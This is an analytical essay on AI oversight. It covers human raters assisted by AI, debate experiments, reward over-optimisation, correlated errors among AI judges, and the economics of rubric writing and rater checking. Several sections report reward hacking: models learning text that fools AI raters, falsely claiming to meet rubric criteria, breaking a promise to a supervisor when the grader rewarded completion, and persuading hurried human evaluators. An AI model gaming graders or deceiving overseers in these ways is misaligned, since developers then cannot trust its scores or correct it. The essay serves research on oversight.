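A majority vote helps only if raters make different mistakes, and an assistant can lead them all to the same one.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, each with a short explanation. The test covered 122 items on which the model had low confidence:

| | Single raters | Majority vote |
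|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Two suggested answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |

AI suggestions raised the accuracy of single raters by ten points. But voting added almost nothing once all the raters had seen the same suggestions, compared with seven points when they worked without help. The sample is small, so this only hints that the raters' mistakes had become more alike.

GPT-5-mini alone answered 37.7% of these items correctly, so people with its suggestions only matched its accuracy. About two-thirds of their improvement came from items the model had answered correctly, where their accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the model had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

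Showing raters evidence seems to leave them more independent. When Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with more ratings per sentence, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining the majority votes on these sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters had no help.

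A shared AI critique may also make raters' scores more similar. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who worked from the same AI critique gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original human reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Developers usually take agreement between raters as a sign of quality, but here it may only reflect the shared critique.

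Showing raters the AI's labels is a particular problem when their ratings are used to check the AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators who saw the AI's suggested labels became more confident and moved towards those suggestions. Models scored much higher against these assisted labels than against labels from people working alone. A developer who lets people see the AI's verdicts while they rate a correction sample will therefore tend to underestimate the AI's bias and overestimate R².

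One remedy is to ask for the person's own judgement first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after recording an initial label. The output could still point to clues people had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was a vegetarian. This gives the developer an independent human label, but the developer also has to pay for a second look.

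### The effect of practice

The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained experience. In a third round with the same pool of people, Jain and colleagues found that single raters without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. Practice had raised their accuracy about as much as evidence had for less experienced raters.

Evidence now made no significant difference. With routing and majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% and lowered overall accuracy with routing to 88.9%.

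These results also cast some doubt on the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unassisted ratings in that comparison came from the first round, whereas the experiment with evidence was open to people who had taken part before. Some of the two-point difference may therefore be due to practice. The difference was 0.2 points in the third round, which is a fairer comparison because both groups worked at the same time.

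If practice matters this much, an assistant that saves raters effort could make them worse in the long run. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker whose output depends on effort plus a contribution from skill and AI. The worker stops adding effort when more is no longer worth the trouble, and reaches that point sooner when the AI contributes more. With fixed skill and a reliable AI, output does not fall. But if people build skill through effort, more help today can mean less skill and lower output later. Output can also fall if the AI sometimes fails, because the worker has put in less effort, expecting it to succeed.

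Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on later tests of what they had learned. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept their skills better than those who delegated the work. If raters learn in the same way, an AI that gives them evidence to interpret should harm their skills less than one that gives them a verdict to copy.

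### Debate with human judges

Debate is a more ambitious form of help. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, which would let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

The opposing fact-checks in the experiment by Jain and colleagues were a simple one-turn debate. Raters who saw them had the lowest accuracy of any group, though not significantly lower than raters without help. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not benefit when it was right either. They may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as the next longest form of help. The model had also not been trained to argue for a given side.

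*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the people in each experiment started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds.

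Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group happened to start lower and so had more room to improve. With roughly a hundred people per experiment, the nine-point gap in final accuracy between the groups could also be due to chance. The best results came from combining the votes of several people who had read a debate and weighting them by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

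The difference between the two experiments fits earlier research, in which debate helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked. The raters in the fact-checking experiment could look things up themselves, so the AI could give them less new information.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as someone judging a single adviser. But in the experiments the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a good assistant is wrong far less often. The experiments are therefore a better guide to cases where an AI may be trying to mislead its overseer than to ordinary chatbot use.

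Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the same claims. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92.9%. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of some other models. A developer who only wanted correct answers to these questions would get much better results by asking an AI than by showing people a debate. But debate is meant for questions where nobody can trust the AI's answer, so questions that several models already answer well are a poor test of it.

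### When the assisted rater beats the assistant

Even when an assistant improves a person's accuracy, paying that person is worthwhile only if the assisted person is more accurate than the assistant alone on the same items. People given quoted evidence beat the assistant by 73.3% to 60.5% on the 280 uncertain sentences. People given two suggested answers barely beat it, by 38.3% to 37.7%. On the full set of sentences in the fact-checking experiment, even assisted raters were less accurate than the AI, so their work on the sentences where it was confident did not improve accuracy.

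Assisted people have often failed this test. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a model that points out bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone, according to Jain and colleagues. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies that combining people with AI often failed to improve performance. Losses were larger when the task was to make a decision, as in rating, than when it was to create something. Teams were more likely to gain when the people alone were better than the AI, as they were on the 280 sentences.

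Vaccaro and colleagues also found that gains were more likely when the AI did part of a task instead of all of it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a version of this. GPT-5-mini split each of the uncertain items into about nine subtasks, passed the subtasks it was unsure of to people, and combined the answers. Overall accuracy by majority vote was 29.5%, lower than for either people or the AI alone.

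The method scored 55% on 20 questions that required web searches, compared with 45% for people and 30% for the AI. On questions about long texts, it beat people by 25 points, but people had answered only 0.5% of the subtasks and the score was the same as the AI's. It got all 17 deception items wrong. The model had divided up the surface content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, so nobody had to consider whether the AI in the conversation was deceiving the user.

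The most direct test of what assistance adds to routing comes from economics. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o supplied a probability for each statement, adjusted so that statements rated 70% likely were true about 70% of the time. The first stage, with 1,501 participants, measured how accurate people were at each level of AI probability. From this, the researchers calculated the best way to divide the work, then compared several arrangements in a second stage:

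| Who decided | AI probability shown to people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% |
| People | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | Yes | 74.9% |

Assistance raised people's accuracy by more than three points when they judged every statement, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Letting the AI judge the statements it was confident about and people judge the rest was more accurate than either. Showing people the AI's probabilities for their share of the statements then added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense, because those probabilities were all between about a third and two-thirds, and so gave little indication of whether a statement was true.

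People in this experiment relied on the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, those who saw verdicts relied on the AI too much. Both results could arise if people give an AI's advice moderate weight whatever its quality. They would then follow it too much when it is barely better than a guess and too little when it is nearly always right.

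Statistically combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's also added little. The best combination reached 75.3%, only 0.4 points above the best division of the work. But the people in this experiment saw only the AI's probability. A probability near 50% gives a rater almost no information, while the quotations behind it may still be useful. This could be why evidence helped on uncertain sentences and probabilities did not.

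People can add less to an AI's judgments as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The AI alone would be right on 86.4% of statements, and people who saw its probabilities and judged every statement would be right on 83.0%. The best division of work between them would reach 86.7%, with people judging 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The prediction assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. If better evidence made people ten percentage points more accurate on the statements they judged, overall accuracy would rise by 1.4 percentage points.

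## What changes when a model is trained against the ratings

In training, the model learns to write more of whatever the rater scores highly, including answers that the rater overrates. The answers in a test set stay the same however they are rated, so an AI rater can do well on a test set and still work poorly in training.

Reinforcement learning repeats this many times, and each new batch of answers contains more of whatever scored well in the last one.

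Suppose that 88% of a model's answers are ordinary, 10% are good, and 2% are confident guesses that look excellent but are no better than ordinary. The rater gives 0 points to an ordinary answer, 1 to a good one and 2 to a confident guess, so it is right about 98% of the answers. Each round of training doubles an answer's weight for every point it receives, which means that good answers gain weight twofold and confident guesses fourfold:

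| Round | Good answers | Confident guesses | Average score from the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 27% | 43% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 21% | 67% | 1.56 |
| 5 | 13% | 83% | 1.80 |

The average score rises in every round, but the share of good answers peaks in round 3 and loses most of its gain by round 5. A developer who watches only the average score would miss this decline. The rater hasn't changed, but by round 5 it is right about only 17% of the model's answers.

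*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that rating every answer too generously by the same amount can't make true quality fall while the score rises.

The example also shows why the timing of human ratings matters. If people checked ten random answers before training, they would have an 82% chance of seeing no confident guesses. If they checked ten after round 3, they would almost certainly see at least one, assuming they could recognise it, which is not always true.

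### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

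In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best. The true score, meaning the large model's score, followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The initial gain is α per unit of d, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall.

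More labels led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation, although reward models with fewer than about 2,000 labels were barely better than chance. Every label in this experiment was correct by the large model's standard, but over-optimisation still happened because a reward model has to extrapolate to answers unlike those it was trained on. A reward model trained entirely on human labels has the same weakness, so replacing AI labels with human ones would not remove the problem.

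### AI raters in the training loop

Two AI raters can look equally accurate but have different effects in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained several small AI raters to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. One small rater scored answers directly using a rubric, and another reasoned before scoring. They agreed with the large rater almost equally well, at 89.7 and 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Models trained against the direct scorer got high scores from it but poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, while models trained against the reasoning rater got high scores from both.

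Researchers read about a hundred answers from a Llama model trained against a reasoning rater and found that it had learned to write text that misled AI raters instead of doing what the user asked. Reading a handful would probably have been enough to find the problem. The text misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. On a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's creative writing to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't help. Both raters are OpenAI models, so one from another company might have done better.

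Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed the errors as they built up. They trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions, with an AI rater checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies checked the criteria that the trained model had newly been credited with meeting. These are the shares that all three rejected:

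| AI rater used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three models on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them on 92%. This nine-point gap grew much larger under optimisation. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

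Training against even the better rater didn't produce better answers overall. When the three leading models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and little to things it should avoid. A more accurate AI rater can't fix that, because the rater was already applying the rubric correctly.

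Better instructions for an AI rater can sometimes fix a problem that more ratings can't. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its answers met the criteria, and its average score reached 0.83 out of 1. When the AI rater regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the score fell to 0.42. The regrading required no extra human ratings, although someone first had to notice what the model was doing.

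The same thing happens without any training when a system optimises prompts or single answers. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimiser that rewrote an AI rater's instructions to bring its scores closer to human ones. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the rater stopped giving usable scores and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the change.

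A rater that lacks information can also make answers worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers using feedback from an AI rater that couldn't see the instructions. The answers went from meeting 84% of the constraints to meeting 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, its answers met 87%.

### Shared mistakes

Over-optimisation is worse when the rater and the trained model make the same mistakes, which is likely if they learned from similar data. Suppose each gets 10% of questions wrong and the rater judges answers by comparing them with its own. The rater catches at least 90% of the model's wrong answers if their mistakes are unrelated, but none if their mistakes are identical.

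Shared mistakes also make overrated answers common from the start. If confident guesses made up 8% of answers at round 0 in the first table instead of 2%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary answers, the share of good answers would peak at about 16%, compared with 27%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

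AI raters favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI raters marked open-ended answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across all nine raters, models whose mistakes were more like the rater's got higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Using a rater from another company therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

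Adding more AI raters helps less than it seems to. If n raters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this many independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did the same for other panels:

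| Source | AI raters | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

If the correlation between raters is 0.39, an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Using raters from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between raters from the same family and 0.34 between raters from different families, and the panel did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

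People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli puts the human equivalent of the figures in the last column at 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison favors people, because the correct answer in Kohli's data is whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a mistake that most people share is counted as correct.

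### Models that learn to please their grader

In the example at the start, training found the overrated answers by trial and error. A model that works out what its grader rewards could find them faster. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training encourages models to do this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

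They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and finishing the task meant breaking the promise. These are the rates at which the copies broke it:

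| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had been guided mainly by what the leadership wanted, the two rates would have been reversed. The researchers also taught the models conflicting preferences about trivial matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers more often than earlier versions did. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was weaker on some of the tests, and the released o3 had further training.

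This is a problem for occasional human checks as well as for AI raters. A model that behaves honestly because it expects to be graded on honesty may pass any check it recognises. The grader in these experiments was automated, but I see no reason why a model couldn't learn to please human graders in the same way.

### Exploiting human raters

Models have exploited people's ratings too. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing evaluators who had little time, without making its answers more accurate. The assistants described earlier, whose evasive answers crowdworkers had rewarded, are a milder case.

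If people and AI raters have different weaknesses, a model should be less able to exploit both at once. Suppose that people in the first example also overrate 2% of answers, that their errors are independent of the AI rater's, and that each answer gets the lower of its human and AI scores. Both then overrate only 0.04% of answers. The share of good answers peaks at about 72% instead of 27%, and between rounds 5 and 6 instead of at round 3, but it still falls after that. The weight of overrated answers quadruples each round, so making them 50 times rarer delays the problem by only about three rounds.

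The experiments by Mahmoud, Liu and their colleagues don't test this argument, because they trained each model against a single AI rater. Mahmoud and colleagues did use three raters from different companies, but only to check the results. The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the smaller models. This supports the idea that variety helps, but the experiments didn't involve people or a model trained to raise its score. A proper test would train models against human ratings, AI ratings and a mixture at the same cost, then have careful experts judge the results.

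### Stronger optimisation and the isoquant

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the best evidence on how the need for labels grows. They prove that the true improvement from training can't exceed:

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pN)})

K is the KL divergence, which measures how strongly the developer optimises, and N is the number of labelled comparisons. s is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't help without more labels, and each extra unit of K requires about 2.7 times as many. If 10,000 labels are enough for one value of K, raising K by two requires about 74,000.

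The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model again taking the place of human raters, and the formula fitted the results closely. It also holds when labels contain random errors, so AI raters could supply the extra labels as long as they didn't all make the same mistake. If the number of labels needed grows at this rate, few developers could afford to buy them all from people.

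The theorem assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Fresh labels on the model's latest answers may help more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new labels and retrained the reward model in each of four rounds. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, especially when they kept all the earlier labels, but the gains faded after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. A reward model supplied these labels too, and the experiment didn't test whether a flawed AI rater could have supplied them instead.

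I think fresh human ratings become harder to replace as optimisation grows stronger, as long as the AI rater stays the same. In the first example, more ratings from the same AI rater would never reveal the confident guesses, which grow from 2% of answers to 43% in three rounds. This raises the minimum human input on the isoquant. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments varied the numbers of human and AI ratings and the strength of optimisation together.

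Instead of buying more human ratings, developers can also use a better AI rater, as the results with GPT-OSS-120B show, or stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no outside rater. They measured how much the model's usual answers differed from those it gave when it could see the rubric. The difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models scored the trained model highest. Stopping there avoids the decline but doesn't allow further improvement.

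The minimum number of human ratings may also be small in absolute terms. A few dozen after each round would expose a problem that affects 43% of answers, if people can see what is wrong with those answers. If the model has also learned to mislead people, more of the same human ratings won't help.

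## The work that stays with people: setting standards and checking the AI rater

Human raters can identify a fault only if someone has already decided what counts as one. Developers decide what good behaviour is and write it down as principles or rubrics, which raters then apply to individual items. Someone also has to check the raters, settle disputes over hard cases, and answer for the result to customers, regulators or courts.

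AI can be a close substitute for people within one of these stages even though the stages themselves are complements. A million ratings are worth little if the rubric is wrong, and a good rubric is worth nothing if nobody applies it. In the simplest case:

rating work = human ratings + (AI ratings / k)

oversight = min(standards, rating work, checking)

k is the number of AI ratings that replace one human rating, and each stage is measured by the number of items it can support. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is infinite within the rating stage and zero between stages. The whole process would stop without people, although someone who studied only the rating stage would conclude that developers can do without them.

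### The five-times bound

Suppose a developer spends 1,000 human hours overseeing a batch of 20,000 answers, and 80% of those hours go on rating. The split of the other 200 hours below is invented, but only their total matters for the result:

| Stage | People do everything | AI rates the items | AI also does half of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as good | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing principles and rubrics | 80 | 80 | 20 |
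| Rating items | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking the raters | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Settling disputes | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Answering for the result | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total human hours | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Output per human hour | 1× | 5× | 10× |

If AI takes over a share a of the human hours, output per human hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so a = 0.8 gives a fivefold gain. A faster, cheaper or more accurate AI rater can't increase that gain while the other stages still take 200 human hours. The actual gain may be smaller, because a new AI rater probably needs more checking than experienced people do. If checking rose from 60 hours to 110, total human time would be 250 hours and the gain would be fourfold.

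Halving the time spent on the other stages raises output per hour much more once AI does the rating. With human raters, it cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 900, which raises output per hour by 11%. With AI raters, it cuts the total from 200 hours to 100, which doubles output per hour.

The bound also assumes that the other stages grow in proportion to the number of answers, but some don't. A developer can write a set of general principles once and use it for every batch. Suppose that 150 of the 200 hours are one-off work like this and only 50 recur. After automating the rating, the developer could oversee 17 batches with 1,000 human hours, because (1,000 − 150)/50 = 17. But if every new prompt needs its own rubric, most of the 200 hours recur and the gain stays close to five.

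### Execution, evaluation and chains of tasks

Two recent economic models have a similar structure. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into execution, which produces a first version of something, and evaluation, which judges whether it is correct and fit for use. The human labour needed for a given output is:

human labour = e × s + (1 − e) × r

Here e is the share of tasks that are execution, s is the human labour still needed for each of those tasks, and r is the fraction of evaluation that stays human. Gan assumes that σ is above 1 within execution, so s can fall towards zero as AI improves, but assumes that r can't. If e = 0.8 and r = 1, human labour falls to 0.2 of its original level as s approaches zero, which is the five-times bound. If r = 0.5, it falls to 0.1.

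Gan takes r to be positive on the assumption that organisations can't fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement. The model doesn't specify how large r is, and the employment data don't settle the matter either. White-collar occupations with more execution grew more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022, and Gan concludes that the data don't establish an effect of AI.

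Applying the model to oversight takes care because rating an answer is evaluation in Gan's sense, and AI raters already do it. When AI does the rating, rating behaves like execution, and checking the AI rater becomes the evaluation. What r covers can therefore shrink over time.

Gan also considers what happens when work becomes so easy to produce that people can't check it all. Suppose software can check a fifth of the work, and people have time for half of the remainder. Then 60% gets checked. If the volume of work doubles and the number of people doesn't, only 40% gets checked. People may also check less thoroughly. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, the number of reviews per paper has held at about four since 2021 despite rising submissions, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident.

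This constraint matters when each item needs its own check, as with the actions of an AI agent that can do damage. It matters much less for estimating an average, such as an AI rater's bias. A random sample of a few hundred items measures that bias about as precisely for two million ratings as for 20,000, so people can check a much smaller share of the ratings as the total grows, with little loss of precision.

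People may learn to evaluate work by doing it. If so, AI taking over junior work would mean fewer people become senior evaluators, but the shortage would appear only when the smaller cohorts should have reached seniority. With Gan's illustrative figures, half of the eventual decline arrives about 21 years after that point. No data can test this prediction yet. For oversight, a shortage of the doctors and lawyers who write expert rubrics is probably a bigger concern than a shortage of crowdworkers.

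Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete. AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the output of the last one. If the check fails, the AI tries again. The expected human time is:

time to check the last step / (product of the AI's success rates on all the steps)

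Suppose AI writes a rubric, applies it and resolves the disputed cases. It succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and each attempt takes a person 10 hours to check. Checking every step takes about 33 hours on average (3 × 10/0.9). Letting AI chain the three steps together and checking only the final result takes about 14 hours (10/0.9³), even though the chain fails more often than any single step. Chaining can also justify giving AI a step that a person could do in less time than it takes to check AI's attempts. In one of the paper's examples, AI takes on a step at which it succeeds only 30% of the time, because giving that step to a person would break the chain and require another check.

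In the model, AI could therefore get past the five-times bound by taking over several of the remaining stages at once. But the model assumes that a check at the end reveals a mistake made anywhere in the chain, which is often false in oversight. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the main fault was in the rubrics, so a person who checked only whether the better AI rater had followed them would have missed it.

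Demirer and colleagues assume that manual labour and the labour of managing AI can't substitute for each other within a firm, because every step is necessary. For the economy as a whole, they derive a CES function in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. Substitution happens at this level because more firms find AI worthwhile when managing it gets cheaper. But the lack of substitution within firms and the range of σ are both assumptions, so the model shows how AI could do most of the steps while σ stays low, but doesn't show that oversight works this way.

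### What people write in place of labels

People now often give their input as written standards, such as the principles in Bai and colleagues' constitution. A rubric is usually more specific than these principles and can apply to a single prompt.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such collections at the data company Scale AI. People wrote about 60,000 criteria for some 4,200 prompts, averaging about 10 per general question and 18 per question in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. Each criterion has a weight, so an answer to a question about how to detect carbon dioxide might earn 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward in training.

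The AI grader applies each criterion about 24 times, because it grades eight answers per prompt in each of three passes through the data. The 33,554 criteria in the science training set therefore produce some 800,000 verdicts.

People also had to produce a test set for the AI graders by grading two to six answers to each of 1,000 prompts against the rubrics. If they applied every criterion, they made at least 28,000 yes/no judgements, so checking the graders was not a small job compared with writing the criteria. Given one criterion that an answer met and one that an answer didn't, the AI graders ranked the pair correctly 77% of the time on average for science questions, compared with 81% for general questions.

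Rezaei and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with different rewards. These are its win rates on held-out prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

| Reward used in training | General questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39% | 32% |
| AI score without a rubric | 51% | 44% |
| AI-written rubrics | 53% | 46% |
| Human-written rubrics | 62% | 52% |
| Human-written rubrics with AI additions | 68% | 57–61% |

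AI-written rubrics were hardly better than no rubric, whereas human-written ones clearly helped. Part of this advantage may be due to response length. On AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, the win rate was 46% with human-written rubrics and 40% with AI-written ones, but both were 28% after an adjustment for length. The AI-written rubrics also came from o3-mini, which is weak by current standards.

The best results came from human-written rubrics that an AI kept adding to during training. The AI compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover, and added about eight criteria per prompt. Some of these penalised padding and other tricks the model had picked up, which people could hardly have foreseen when writing the rubric. The main comparisons don't include AI additions to AI-written rubrics, so it is unclear how much starting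 from a human-written rubric mattered.

### Rubrics written by AI

If AI could write rubrics as well as experts do, the second-largest entry in the table of hours would shrink too. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI judges choose between two answers to each of 1,147 prompts. The judges were 27 points less accurate with AI-written rubrics than with human ones, and using more computation didn't close the gap. The AI rubrics tended to cover explicit instructions but miss implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini chose the better answer in only 40% of the pairs.

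Experts rate AI-written rubrics nearly as highly as rubrics written by experts. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts gave AI-written rubrics for AI agents' tasks average scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for expert-designed rubrics. The AI sometimes missed unusual cases, such as what an agent should do when a website requires proof that it is human. An omission like this lowers a reader's score only slightly but can do a lot of harm in training. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital city, so an answer that does this but contains another factual error still earns full reward.

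*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three newer models write rubrics, using 105 health questions that already had expert-written ones. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question, then edited its answer to meet every criterion in a model's rubric. If that rubric were a good target, the edited answer should also have met more of the expert criteria. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met 11% of the expert criteria that the original answers had failed. With rubrics from the other two models, the gain wasn't distinguishable from zero.

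Editing the answers to fail the AI-written rubrics had a much larger effect, making them fail 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. AI-written rubrics therefore seem useful for detecting that a model has got worse, but much less useful for improving a good model.

This doesn't prove that the experts' rubrics were better. Editing answers to satisfy the experts' rubrics hardly raised the answers' scores on the AI rubrics either, so the two kinds of rubric agree on the basics but disagree about what else a good answer needs, as two doctors might. A fairer test would measure how much editing answers to satisfy one expert's rubric raises their scores on another expert's, but the main experiments don't include this.

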